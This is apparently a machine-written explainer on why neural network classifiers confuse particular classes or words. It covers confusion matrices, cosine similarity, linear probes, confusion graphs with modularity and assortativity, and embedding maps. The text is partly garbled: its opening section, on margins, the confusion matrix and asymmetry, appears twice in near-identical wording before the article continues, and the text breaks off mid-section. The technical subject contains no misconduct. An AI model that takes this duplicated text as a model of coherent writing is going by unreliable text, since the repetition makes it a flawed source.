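# Why a neural network confuses particular classes or words, and how the reasons are found and checked

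## What does it mean for a neural network to confuse two classes or two words?

A neural network classifier is a computer program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network until its labels mostly agree with those on a large set of examples. The remaining mistakes usually follow a pattern. For example, a network trained on photographs of trees might label four in ten oaks as maples and almost none as pines. Many networks that represent words have a related fault in that they give the opposites "hot" and "cold" nearly the same numerical description.

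Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, look for such confusions and try to explain them. For example, they might say that a network mistakes certain oaks for maples because the oaks' leaves are red. Such an explanation can be false even if it convinces everyone who looks at the photographs.

### Embeddings, scores and the margin

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set out the usual arrangement. All the layers before the last one together turn an input x into a list of numbers, h(x). This vector is the embedding of the input, and the space of all such vectors is the embedding space. The last layer holds, for each class k, a weight vector w_k of the same length as h and a single number b_k, the bias. The score of class k is

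w_k·h + b_k

where the dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

Take an invented photograph of an oak whose embedding has only two entries, h = (2, 1). Let the weights be (0.5, 1) for oak and (1, 0.5) for maple, with both biases zero. Oak scores 2.0 and maple 2.5, so the network outputs "maple". The margin of oak over maple is the difference between the two scores:

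(w_oak − w_maple)·h + (b_oak − b_maple) = −0.5

When a network mislabels a photograph, the true class has a negative margin against some rival. A single case is an error, while a confusion is a systematic tendency for the margin against the same rival to be negative across a sizeable share of a class. Because the margin is a sum over the entries of h, researchers can try to divide it among features. The boundary between the two classes is the set of points where the margin is zero, which forms a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more.

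### The confusion matrix

Researchers find confusions by counting the labels the network gives to test images it did not see in training. Here is an invented result for three kinds of tree, with each count followed by its share of the row.

| True class | Labelled maple | Labelled oak | Labelled pine | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 360 (0.90) | 20 (0.05) | 20 (0.05) | 400 |
| Oak | 20 (0.40) | 29 (0.58) | 1 (0.02) | 50 |
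| Pine | 2 (0.02) | 3 (0.03) | 95 (0.95) | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix. Going by the counts, maple and oak look evenly confused, with 20 mistakes each way. But the test set holds eight times as many maples as oaks. Row normalisation, which divides each count by the total of its row, corrects for this. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, write C_s,t for the resulting entry: the share of inputs from class s that receive label t. The network takes 40% of the oaks for maples and only 5% of the maples for oaks. Overall accuracy is 88%, a figure that gives no hint of the trouble with oaks. (Some authors put the predicted classes in the rows, so it pays to check which way round a published matrix runs.)

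Real matrices can be more lopsided than this one. In a worked example from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a small network was trained on 400 photographs each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks. On 150 test images per class, it labelled 103 trucks as automobiles but only 2 automobiles as trucks. It confused cats and dogs in both directions, labelling 68 cats as dogs and 47 dogs as cats. One can't tell from the matrix whether the network mislabelled so many trucks because it was trained on fewer of them or for some other reason. Finding out would require training it again with equal numbers of each class.

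Subtracting the confusion rate in one direction from the rate in the other gives a simple measure of asymmetry. For the invented oaks and maples, it is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) applies this index to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes video and text, using 45 test videos per emotion. The index was large for pairs of one rare and one common emotion, because the model mistook the rare emotion for the common one more often than the reverse. It was close to zero for pairs of similar common emotions, which suggests that similarity of meaning alone does not produce the asymmetry.

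People also make asymmetric errors, but in a different pattern. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared human and network answers to the same distorted photographs in 16 categories. Human errors were asymmetric in 71% of class pairs and network errors in 54%. Among asymmetric pairs, the average gap between the two directions was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks. The cutoff for counting a pair as asymmetric was so low that a single stray answer could be enough, so I would not rely on the exact percentages.

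## What does it mean for a neural network to confuse two classes or two words?

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, one label from a fixed list. It learns its rules through training, which adjusts the numbers inside the network until its labels mostly agree with those on a large set of examples. Its remaining mistakes usually have a pattern. For example, a network trained on photographs of trees might label four in ten oaks as maples and almost none as pines. Many networks that represent words have a related fault. They give "hot" and "cold" nearly the same numerical description, although the words are opposites.

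Researchers in interpretability, also called explainable AI, look for such confusions and try to explain why they occur. For example, they might say that a network classifies certain photographs of oaks as maples because the leaves are red. Such an explanation can be false even when it convinces everyone who looks at the photographs.

### Embeddings, scores and the margin

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, set out the usual arrangement. All the layers before the last one together turn an input x into a list of numbers, h(x). This vector is the embedding of the input, and the space of all such vectors is the embedding space. The last layer holds, for each class k, a weight vector w_k of the same length as h and a single number b_k, the bias. The score of class k is

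w_k·h + b_k

where the dot means: multiply the matching entries and add up the products. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

Take an invented photograph of an oak whose embedding has only two entries, h = (2, 1). Let the weights be (0.5, 1) for oak and (1, 0.5) for maple, with both biases zero. Oak scores 2.0 and maple 2.5, so the network outputs "maple". The margin of oak over maple is the difference between the two scores:

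(w_oak − w_maple)·h + (b_oak − b_maple) = −0.5

Whenever a network mislabels a photograph, the true class has a negative margin against some rival. One such photograph is an error, and it becomes part of a confusion when the margin against the same rival is systematically negative for a sizeable share of the class. The margin is a sum over the entries of h, so researchers can try to divide it among features. The boundary between the two classes is where the margin equals zero, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat surface in more.

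### The confusion matrix

One finds confusions by counting labels on test images that the network did not see in training. Here is an invented result for three kinds of tree, with each count followed by its share of the row.

| True class | Labelled maple | Labelled oak | Labelled pine | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | 360 (0.90) | 20 (0.05) | 20 (0.05) | 400 |
| Oak | 20 (0.40) | 29 (0.58) | 1 (0.02) | 50 |
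| Pine | 2 (0.02) | 3 (0.03) | 95 (0.95) | 100 |

This is a confusion matrix. Going by the counts, maple and oak look evenly confused, with 20 mistakes each way. But the test set holds eight times as many maples as oaks. Row normalisation, which divides each count by the total of its row, corrects for this. Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues (2026), in *The Confusion is Real*, write C_s,t for the resulting entry: the share of inputs from class s that receive label t. The network takes 40% of the oaks for maples and only 5% of the maples for oaks. Overall accuracy is 88%, a figure that gives no hint of the trouble with oaks. (Some authors put the predicted classes in the rows, so it pays to check which way round a published matrix runs.)

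Real matrices can be more lopsided than this one. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives a worked example of a small network trained on 400 photographs each of cats, dogs and automobiles but only 90 of trucks. On 150 test images per class, it labelled 103 trucks as automobiles and 2 automobiles as trucks. It confused cats and dogs in both directions, labelling 68 cats as dogs and 47 dogs as cats. The shortage of trucks in training may explain why so many were labelled automobiles, but there could be some other reason, and the matrix cannot show which. One would have to train the network again with equal numbers of each class to find out.

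Subtracting the error rate in one direction from the rate in the other measures the asymmetry. For the invented oaks and maples, it is 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) applies this index to Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes both images and text, on 45 test videos per emotion. The index was large for pairs of a rare and a common emotion, with the model mistaking the rare one for the common one more often than the reverse. It was close to zero for pairs of common emotions with similar meanings, which suggests that similarity of meaning alone does not cause the asymmetry.

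People, like networks, mistake some classes for others more often than the reverse, but in a different pattern. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared human and network answers to the same distorted photographs in 16 categories. Human errors were asymmetric in 71% of class pairs and network errors in 54%. In those asymmetric pairs, the average gap between the two directions was 0.042 for people and 0.141 for networks. The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the cutoff was so low that a single stray answer could be enough to count a pair as asymmetric.

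### Wrong labels and close vectors

A confusion matrix records a network's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the network places two classes close together in the embedding space, because a network can confuse classes without placing them close together, and can place them close together without confusing them.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

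cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Here |u| is the length of u. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

Suppose class A has the embeddings (10, 1), (11, 1) and (12, 1), and class B has (10, −1), (11, −1) and (12, −1). The lowest cosine similarity between an A and a B is 99/101, or about 0.98, for (10, 1) and (10, −1). The classes are nearly identical by this measure, but the horizontal axis separates them perfectly because the second entry is positive for every A and negative for every B. With weights (0, 1) for A, (0, −1) for B and zero biases, the network scores the correct class 2 higher than the other for every example, so it makes no mistakes. The cosine similarity is high because all six vectors have a large first entry. After the overall mean, (11, 0), is subtracted, the class averages point in opposite directions, with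 a cosine of −1.

If the embeddings stay the same but the bias of B is raised to 3, each A scores 1 for its own class and 2 for B. The network then labels every A as B, while still labeling every B correctly, even though the embeddings contain enough information to separate the two classes. This is one way confusion can be asymmetric. The distance from A to B is the same as from B to A, but the boundary doesn't have to lie midway between them.

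Fröhlich and colleagues distinguish the two with linear probes, which are simple linear classifiers trained on the vectors of a chosen layer. They train one probe on the true labels, and its accuracy measures how well a flat boundary could separate the classes at that layer. They train another on the labels the network gave, and this probe reproduces the network's behaviour, including its mistakes.

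Measured embeddings look much like the invented ones. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports two classes of map pixels whose average directions are 42.2° apart, a cosine of about 0.74. Assigning each pixel to the class with the nearer average is still right 90.2% of the time. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), embeddings of any two invoices from the text model DeBERTa had an average cosine between 0.93 and 0.97, but invoices of the same category were still closer to each other than to the rest. This crowding into a narrow cone is called anisotropy.

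In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) found an average cosine of 0.984 between sentence vectors from the language model RoBERTa. A small non-linear probe on such vectors still judged whether a sentence was positive or negative with 87.7% accuracy, though in a single run and on different sentences. Their results for another model, Mamba, appear to show closeness causing confusion. Its internal states had an average cosine of 0.9999, and a probe trained on them to recognise acceptable sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in one class. Wagh and Singh conclude that the states are in effect constant. But the same kind of state gave 79.0% accuracy at telling positive sentences from negative ones, where a constant input would give only about 50% because the two answers are about equally common. Closeness therefore does not seem to be the whole explanation for the probe's failure on acceptability.

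The cosine can also change while the network's outputs stay exactly the same. If we divide the first entry of all six invented embeddings by 10 and multiply the first entry of every weight vector by 10, all scores stay the same. But (10, 1) and (10, −1) become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine drops from 0.98 to 0. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that some linear recommender models can be rescaled in this way. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues could choose a scaling that gave every item a similarity of zero to every other item. A different training penalty, similar to the weight decay common in deep learning, prevented this rescaling and gave unique cosines, but these are not guaranteed to match similarity of meaning. The researchers expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems but did not prove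 it.

Long training can also remove information about which classes resemble each other from the class averages. Papyan and colleagues kept training image classifiers well past the point where they made almost no errors on their training images. The class averages, measured from their common centre, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. At that limit, the average for maple would be as far from the average for pine as from the average for oak, so the averages alone could not predict which trees the network will confuse in new photographs.

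### Words and their senses

With words, there is often no label to get wrong. Older systems such as word2vec and GloVe give each written word one fixed vector, called a static embedding. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists "west", "north" and "south" among the nearest neighbours of "east" in GloVe. The neighbours of "expensive" include "pricey" but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Opposites belong to the same subject. For example, *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) notes that "hot" and "cold" both concern temperature. People call this closeness confusion when it is unwanted, which depends on the use. It may help someone searching for articles about prices, but it causes problems if a booking program treats "expensive" and "inexpensive" as interchangeable.

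A word sense is one of the distinct meanings of a written form. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, gives "mouse" as an example of a dictionary form, which can have several senses. Two senses of "mouse" are the animal and the computer device. A static embedding has only one vector for the word, so it cannot separate them. BERT and later language models use contextual embeddings, which means they compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the words around it. For these models, the question is whether the vectors for one sense lie apart from those for the other or mix with them.

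*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found that, after correcting for anisotropy, a static vector could account on average for less than 5% of the variation in a word's contextual vectors. A similarity score for two words in a contextual model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which occurrences were compared or how they were averaged. The score also needs a baseline, because a cosine that indicates related words in one model may be typical of random pairs in another. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) found higher cosines between randomly chosen words in embeddings from several large language models, including LLaMA, than in older kinds of embeddings.

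Confusion between words can also be defined with labels, by treating each word as a class. In *Rethinking Word Similarity*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which word a BERT embedding came from. Given one training example for each of 1,000 words, the classifiers picked the correct word 90% of the time on average. Zhou and colleagues then measured similarity by the probability that an embedding of one word is given another word's label. Unlike cosine similarity, this measure depends on which word is being classified. An embedding of "cat" is more likely to be labeled "animal" than an embedding of "animal" is to be labeled "cat".

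### Three kinds of answer to "why"

If 18 of the 20 oaks that the invented network labelled as maples have red leaves, then "they have red leaves" describes what most of the confused examples share. To support this description, we need to compare them with the other oaks. If 26 of the 29 correctly labelled oaks are also red, the proportion is about 90% in both groups, and leaf colour doesn't explain the confusion. The description should also hold for new photographs that weren't used to come up with it.

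To find out which features moved the score, one can instead use feature attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defines as dividing a single prediction into contributions from separate features. For example, part of maple's lead might come from the leaf pixels and part from the bark. This requires computations on the network itself and a stated reference against which the contributions are measured. Red leaves may add a lot compared with green leaves but very little compared with brown ones. According to the same survey, most attribution methods measure association relative to such a reference and do not by themselves establish what would happen if somebody changed the leaves.

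The strongest answer names a cause whose removal would end the confusion, and supporting it requires an intervention. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactual claims about a single case. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. A probe that can read leaf colour from a layer shows an association, but the network may not use the colour. If recolouring the leaves in many photographs lowers the share of oaks labelled maple, that is an effect of an intervention. The claim that a particular oak would have been labelled correctly with green leaves is a counterfactual, and testing it requires changing the leaf colour in that photograph and nothing else. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions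 and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) adds that a property with an effect across a whole dataset may have none on a particular image, where something else may hide or outweigh it.

Recolouring a photograph tests what the finished network responds to, but finding out why it came to respond that way requires changing the training. Suppose that adding 200 photographs of red-leaved oaks and retraining lowers the share of oaks labelled maple from 0.40 to 0.10, while adding 200 photographs of ordinary oaks instead leaves it near 0.40. Then the lack of red-leaved oaks in the training data is probably the cause. If both additions lower the share equally, the training data probably had too few oaks of any kind.

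## Which classes does a network confuse, and where in the network does it start?

A confusion matrix for three classes is easy to read, but one for 1,000 classes has a million cells. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) uses a 1,000-class test from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet, an early image classifier, mislabelled 42.6% of the 50,000 test photographs, or about 21,300. These errors fall in the 999,000 cells off the diagonal, so at least 97% of those cells were empty. The filled cells are barely visible when each cell is one pixel on a screen, and they form no pattern if the classes are in no particular order.

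### Earlier ways to read a large matrix

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues reordered the confusion matrix so that similar classes were next to each other. More than 98% of the mistakes then fell into two square blocks on the diagonal, one for natural objects such as animals and one for artefacts such as vehicles. If mistakes were unrelated to this division and the two groups were equally large, only about half would fall there. Each block contained smaller blocks. Sorting the classes by WordNet, a database that files each English noun under a broader one, gave the same grouping, although the networks had no access to WordNet in training. The mistakes outside the blocks are often surprising, and there are few enough for a person to check one at a time. For classes without a ready-made hierarchy, Kang and Lin (2021) compute one from the confusion matrix in *Computing Class Hierarchies from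 Classifiers*, which covers image, text and music classifiers.

In the 2017 study, Alsallakh and colleagues also examined when in training and where in the network the groups separate. The two blocks were already visible after one epoch (one pass through the training photographs). The team then trained linear probes on the features of individual layers and made a confusion matrix from each probe's predictions. Early layers separated the broad groups almost as well as the output did, but separating similar classes required deeper layers. Some classes were exceptions. In GoogLeNet, a deeper network than AlexNet, a classifier on intermediate features recognised ping-pong balls and horizontal bars more accurately than the output layer did. Later layers can therefore lose a distinction that was available earlier, so a confusion doesn't have to begin in the early layers.

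Sorting helps less when nearly all the cells are empty. Alsallakh, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Classification Structure of Large-Scale Classifiers*, therefore compared scores instead of labels. Two classes count as similar if their scores tend to rise and fall together over many images. The measure is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

ρ(a, b) = (mean of P_a·P_b − mean of P_a × mean of P_b) / (s_a·s_b)

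where P_a is the score of class a and s_a is the standard deviation of that score. A correctly labelled oak still adds to the similarity of oak and maple if maple also scored high, and the method needs no true labels at all. But ρ(a, b) always equals ρ(b, a), so it can't show that a network takes oaks for maples more often than the reverse.

The scores can suggest a reason for a confusion, which researchers can then check. In a network that recognises 2,622 celebrities, the similarities revealed a group of people who usually wear glasses. When the researchers tested the network on photographs of these people without glasses, the scores dropped and the network often named somebody else.

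*ConfusionFlow* (Hinterreiter, Ruch and colleagues, 2019) shows how confusions develop during training by replacing the number in each cell of the confusion matrix with a curve over the epochs. Hinterreiter and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which its makers grouped into 20 superclasses of five. Their network rarely confused rockets with other vehicles, but after too much training it began to label some tractors and buses as rockets. This is easy to overlook in the sparse matrix of the finished network. Because the curves need space, the display works well for up to about 15 classes and becomes hard to read beyond 20, so they had to select or merge classes to use it on CIFAR-100.

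*Confusion Graph* (Jin, Dou and colleagues, 2017) represents a network's confusions as a graph. Each class is a point, and the weight of the line between two classes measures how strongly the network confuses them. To compute the weights, the researchers took the five highest-scoring classes for each test image and rescaled their scores to add up to 1. In their example, which uses only three classes, a picture of a cat scores 0.5 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer. Rescaling gives 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, so the picture adds 0.25 to the line between cat and dog and 0.125 to the line between cat and deer.

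Jin and colleagues then deleted the weak lines and used an algorithm to find communities, which are groups of classes with strong lines to each other and weak lines to classes outside the group. On CIFAR-100, snakes and worms formed a community, although they belong to different superclasses. So did beds, televisions and keyboards, which don't look alike but appear together in pictures of rooms. The researchers worked out the reasons for these groupings by comparing the groups with the photographs. The lines have no direction, and the researchers looked only at the output of fully trained networks.

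### Probing the hidden layers

Fröhlich and colleagues developed GRAPHIC, a method that uses graphs to study class confusion across a network's layers and over training. They attach a linear probe to a hidden layer, use it to label images that the probe itself was not trained on, and count its answers in a confusion matrix. They repeat this for several layers and epochs to get a series of matrices for one network.

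As the previous section mentioned, they train some probes on the true labels, to measure how separable the classes are, and others on the network's own labels, to reproduce its behaviour. One formula covers both. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

L = λ·CE(z, y) + (1 − λ)·CE(z, ỹ)

Here z is the probe's output, y is the true label and ỹ is the network's label. CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the given label, so it is close to zero when that probability is near 1. The weight given to the true labels is λ, a number between 0 and 1. If the network labels a photograph of an oak as maple, training pushes the probe towards "oak" when λ = 1 and towards "maple" when λ = 0.

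Early in the training of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, probes with λ = 1 were more accurate than the network itself. The probed layers already contained information that the network's own last layer did not yet use well. These probes therefore show what information can be read from a layer, but not whether the network uses it.

With λ = 0, the probe's accuracy at the final layer matched the network's, so Fröhlich and colleagues prefer this setting for studying what the network has learned. Results from earlier layers need more careful interpretation because the network gives no labels there. The probe is a new classifier that predicts the network's final answer from partly processed information. If a probe on the second layer mistakes a flatfish for a man, the network may still classify the image correctly, because later layers can separate the two classes.

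Fröhlich and colleagues experimented on two networks. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture. It reached 70.26% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 71 epochs. The second, which they call EffVit, is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them to one another. They trained it on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They used 80% of the training images to train the probes, and the other 20% and a separate validation set to compute the matrices.

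Training probes with five different random starts hardly changed the strength of the groups in the graphs. But all five used the same trained network, so this is little evidence about whether a second ResNet-50 would have the same confusions. The method also takes a lot of computing. Probing four layers at 15 epochs would take about ten hours on one NVIDIA V100 graphics card, even if each probe stopped training as soon as it no longer improved.

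### The matrix as a directed graph

Fröhlich and colleagues turn a confusion matrix into a graph by setting the diagonal to zero, which leaves only the mistakes, and using each entry C_s,t as the weight of an arrow from class s to class t. A class's out-degree is the total weight of the arrows leaving it, which equals the share of its images that get a wrong label. Its in-degree is the total weight of the arrows arriving, which is high if the network often gives that label to images of other classes.

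Here is an invented graph for two trees and two pets, written as a table:

| True class | To maple | To oak | To cat | To dog | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maple | – | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Oak | 0.4 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Cat | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Dog | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.1 |
| In-degree | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Most mistakes stay among the trees or among the pets. Modularity measures how far this goes beyond what one would expect from the degrees alone:

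Q = (1/t) · Σ (C_i,j − out_i · in_j / t)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of classes i and j in the same group, including each class paired with itself, and t is the total weight of all arrows. (The GRAPHIC paper swaps the in-degree and the out-degree in this formula, which gives the same Q.)

In the example, t = 1. Arrows from tree to tree have a total weight of 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. The trees have a combined out-degree of 0.5 and a combined in-degree of 0.6, so if mistakes were independent of the groups, the expected weight would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The trees therefore contribute 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to Q. For the pets, the actual weight is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the expected weight is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which adds another 0.2, so Q = 0.4. Grouping maple with cat and oak with dog instead gives Q = −0.4, and putting all four in one group gives Q = 0.

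There are 15 ways to group four classes, and separating trees from pets gives the highest Q. With 100 classes there are too many groupings to try them all, so an algorithm searches for one with a high Q and also determines the number of groups. Fröhlich and colleagues treat Q values above 0.3 as evidence of real groups, following the physicist Mark Newman.

Assortativity, also from Newman, tests a grouping that a person has chosen in advance. Let E_u,v be the average weight of the arrows from classes in group u to classes in group v, rescaled so that all the entries of E add up to 1. Let a_u be the sum of row u and b_u the sum of column u. Then

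r = (Σ E_u,u − Σ a_u·b_u) / (1 − Σ a_u·b_u)

A value of 1 means all confusions stay within the groups, and 0 means the groups make no difference. For trees and pets, the entries within groups are 0.5 and 0.4, the row sums are 0.5 and 0.5, and the column sums are 0.6 and 0.4. This gives r = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Averaging matters when the groups differ in size, because a large group would otherwise contain many confusions just from having many classes.

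### From hubs to groups

After one epoch, ResNet-50 classified about 3% of images correctly, and a few classes accounted for a large share of its wrong labels. Fröhlich and colleagues call these classes hubs, and in this run they were computer keyboard, sea and possum. When the researchers kept the same initial weights but changed the order of the training images, road replaced sea and bear replaced possum, while keyboard remained a hub. The earliest confusions therefore depend partly on the order of the training images. An empty cell in the confusion matrix at this stage is also weak evidence that the network can tell two classes apart, because it may be labeling most images of both as keyboards.

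As training went on, groups that make sense to a person, such as trees, animals and humans, replaced the hubs. By the end there were more groups, with fewer confusions between them. The division between natural and man-made things was already fairly assortative after the first epoch, much as in the ImageNet matrices of 2017. Random groups of the same sizes had an assortativity close to zero, so group size doesn't explain the result. The official CIFAR-100 superclasses fitted the confusions poorly, probably because they split mammals by size and habitat.

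Some classes were hard for both networks. Otter and girl were among the five classes with the highest out-degree in both, and motorcycle, road and sunflower were among the five with the lowest. Since the two networks work quite differently, the difficulty probably comes at least partly from the images.

Differences between layers depended on the kind of network. In ResNet-50, early layers had more confusions and less distinct groups than the last layer, and the classes became easier to separate at every layer during training. In the vision transformer, probes on the early stages became more accurate and then less accurate as training went on. The same happened in versions with 4, 8 and 12 stages and on Tiny ImageNet. If a probe on an early stage of a trained transformer confuses two classes, they may have been easier to separate at that stage earlier in training.

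In *ChannelExplorer*, Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen object to treating early layers as classifiers. They argue that early layers in modern networks only extract simple features, such as edges, that later layers use. For each layer, their tool compares which channels, or feature detectors, respond most strongly to each image. If two images have ten such channels each and share five, their similarity is 5/15, or one third. The tool averages these similarities over images and merges the most similar classes step by step, producing a separate class hierarchy for every layer. This avoids training a probe but has a similar weakness, because two classes can share many features and still get different labels. I think early-layer graphs are most useful as a list of pairs to look into.

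The graphs also become less informative when a network makes few mistakes. By the end of training, EffVit was almost 100% accurate on the CIFAR-100 training images, so the graph's high modularity was based on only a few confusions. The validation images gave a more useful graph because the network still made more mistakes on them.

### Flatfish, trees and people

The graph for the second layer of ResNet-50 had a strong arrow from flatfish to man and no notable arrow in the other direction. Flatfish was also in the same group as the human classes. Fröhlich and colleagues found that many of the flatfish photographs showed anglers holding up their catch. This explains the direction well, since men often appear in photographs of flatfish but the reverse is rare.

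In the last layer the arrow was still there but much weaker, and flatfish had left the human group. Jin and colleagues had put flatfish with the other water animals. Fröhlich and colleagues attribute the difference to the deletion of weak lines, and point out that undirected lines average out one-sided confusions. That may be right, but the older study also used a different, much simpler network. Running both methods on the same network would test their explanation.

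Maple and oak had one of the strongest connections in the graph, and the arrow from maple to oak was heavier than the one from oak to maple. Jin and colleagues had also found a community of trees, and thought similar foliage was the reason. Fröhlich and colleagues instead noticed that the maples often had red or yellow autumn leaves, while the oaks were mostly green. If the network relies on leaf colour, it should mistake green maples for oaks. Both explanations come from people looking at photographs, and the graph is consistent with both.

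To test theirs, Fröhlich and colleagues recoloured the leaves in ten photographs by hand, five of each species:

| Photographs | Change of colour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 maples | Autumn colours to green | Two changed from maple to oak, one to willow |
| 2 maples | Green to autumn colours | One changed from oak to maple; one stayed maple, with its probability rising from 14.62% to 15.67% |
| 5 oaks | Green to autumn colours | Two changed from oak to maple; three stayed oak, but maple became more probable |

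Six of the ten labels changed, so leaf colour seems to affect the network's answer. The effect was weaker for the oaks, most of which kept their label. Ten photographs are too few to show how much of the confusion is due to colour, and there was no comparison with another edit of the same size.

On Tiny ImageNet, the graph revealed problems with the class list. EffVit often classified convertibles as sports cars, and many of the photographs labelled "sports car" show convertibles. It also confused tabby cats with Egyptian cats. Tabby is a coat pattern, not a breed, and many of the Egyptian cats have it.

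The labels were also suspect for man, woman, boy, girl and baby, which formed a tightly connected group on CIFAR-100. Some photographs show an adult holding a baby, and in others the resolution is too low to tell a boy from a girl. Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people aged 21 to 66 to label such photographs in five questionnaires of 100 questions each. About a third of the images were repeats. The participants also confused boys, girls and babies with one another, though less often than the network did. They gave repeated images a different label 17% of the time. Carelessness explains little of this, since they reported at most two slips per 100 images. For one photograph of a girl, 39% of them chose the correct label the first time and only 23% the second time.

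Ambiguous photographs therefore explain part of this confusion, but they don't explain one difference between the network and people. The network confused women and girls in both directions, while the participants often took girls for women but much more rarely took women for girls. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the network may have learned to recognise women by their bikinis, which many of them wear in CIFAR-100, and so mislabels women who are fully dressed. They had edited photographs to test their idea about the leaves, but they did not do so for this one.

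## Can a person read the reason off a map of the embedding?

A confusion graph can show that a network often labels flatfish as men, but not which photographs of flatfish are responsible. A similarity map makes those photographs easier to find. It shows each photograph as a dot and places dots close together if the network gives their photographs similar embeddings. A person can pick out the places where dots from two classes mix, look at those photographs and guess what they have in common.

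A person can come up with a plausible reason from a map of the embedding, but it may explain a pattern that exists only on the map. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions and the map has two, so some of the groups, gaps and overlaps on the map don't exist in the embedding.

### Similarity maps

Grossmann, Gröller and Waldner (2022), in *Concept splatters*, took the embedding of each picture in Fashion-MNIST from a simple network and projected it to a point on a flat map. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small black-and-white pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The ten classes formed only four clusters. T-shirts, shirts and pullovers overlapped in one cluster, and a few bags and trousers lay among the dresses. These bags and trousers are long and narrow, much like a dress, so shape is an obvious candidate for the reason.

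Most similarity maps are made with one of two projection methods, t-SNE or UMAP. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) describes both as working in two phases. In the first, the method links each input to its neighbours in the full embedding space and weights each link by the probability that the two inputs are neighbours. In the second, it places the points on the map. Linked points attract each other when they are too far apart, and points without a strong link repel each other when they are too close. The map's axes have no meaning of their own. The user sets the neighbourhood size with a parameter called the number of neighbours in UMAP and perplexity in t-SNE.

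A map with ten classes can use one colour per class, but ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and people have trouble telling more than about twelve colours apart. Drawing one dot per class, at the average position of its images, saves space but hides the variation within each class. Another common approach divides the map into a grid and shows one image per cell, which can leave out rare kinds of image. Clustering finds groups of images with similar embeddings, but these groups may not match any category a person would recognise.

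### Concept splatters

Grossmann and colleagues overlay a human-made taxonomy on the map. For Fashion-MNIST, they adapted the menu of an online clothes shop, where shirts are a kind of clothing and clothing is a kind of fashion item. For ImageNet, they used WordNet. The user chooses a level of the taxonomy, such as the one containing "organism" and "artefact", and the tool outlines the areas of a UMAP map where images of each concept are dense. These areas are called concept splatters, and one concept can have several.

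To find the dense areas, the tool estimates the density of a concept's images at every position x on the map:

f(x) = (1 / (n·h)) · Σ K((x − x_j) / h)

Here n is the number of images of the concept, x_j is the map position of image j, and K is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function with its peak at zero. Each image adds a small bump to the density, and the bandwidth h sets how wide the bumps are. (The formula for a two-dimensional map would normally divide by h² instead of h, but at a fixed bandwidth this changes only the scale.) The user also sets a threshold t, and the tool outlines the areas where the density is above t.

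Suppose half of all shirts lie at one spot on the map and the other half at a spot four units away. With h = 1, the density midway between the spots is 27% of the density at either of them. A threshold above this level produces two regions, and a lower one produces a single region. With h = 2 or more, the density has only one peak, so no threshold can produce two regions. Whether shirts form one group or two therefore depends partly on the settings, and a split that appears across a wide range of settings is more trustworthy than one that appears only at a particular value.

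Each region gets a title and some example images, chosen by what Grossmann and colleagues call relevance:

relevance of a concept = images of the concept in the region / all images in the region

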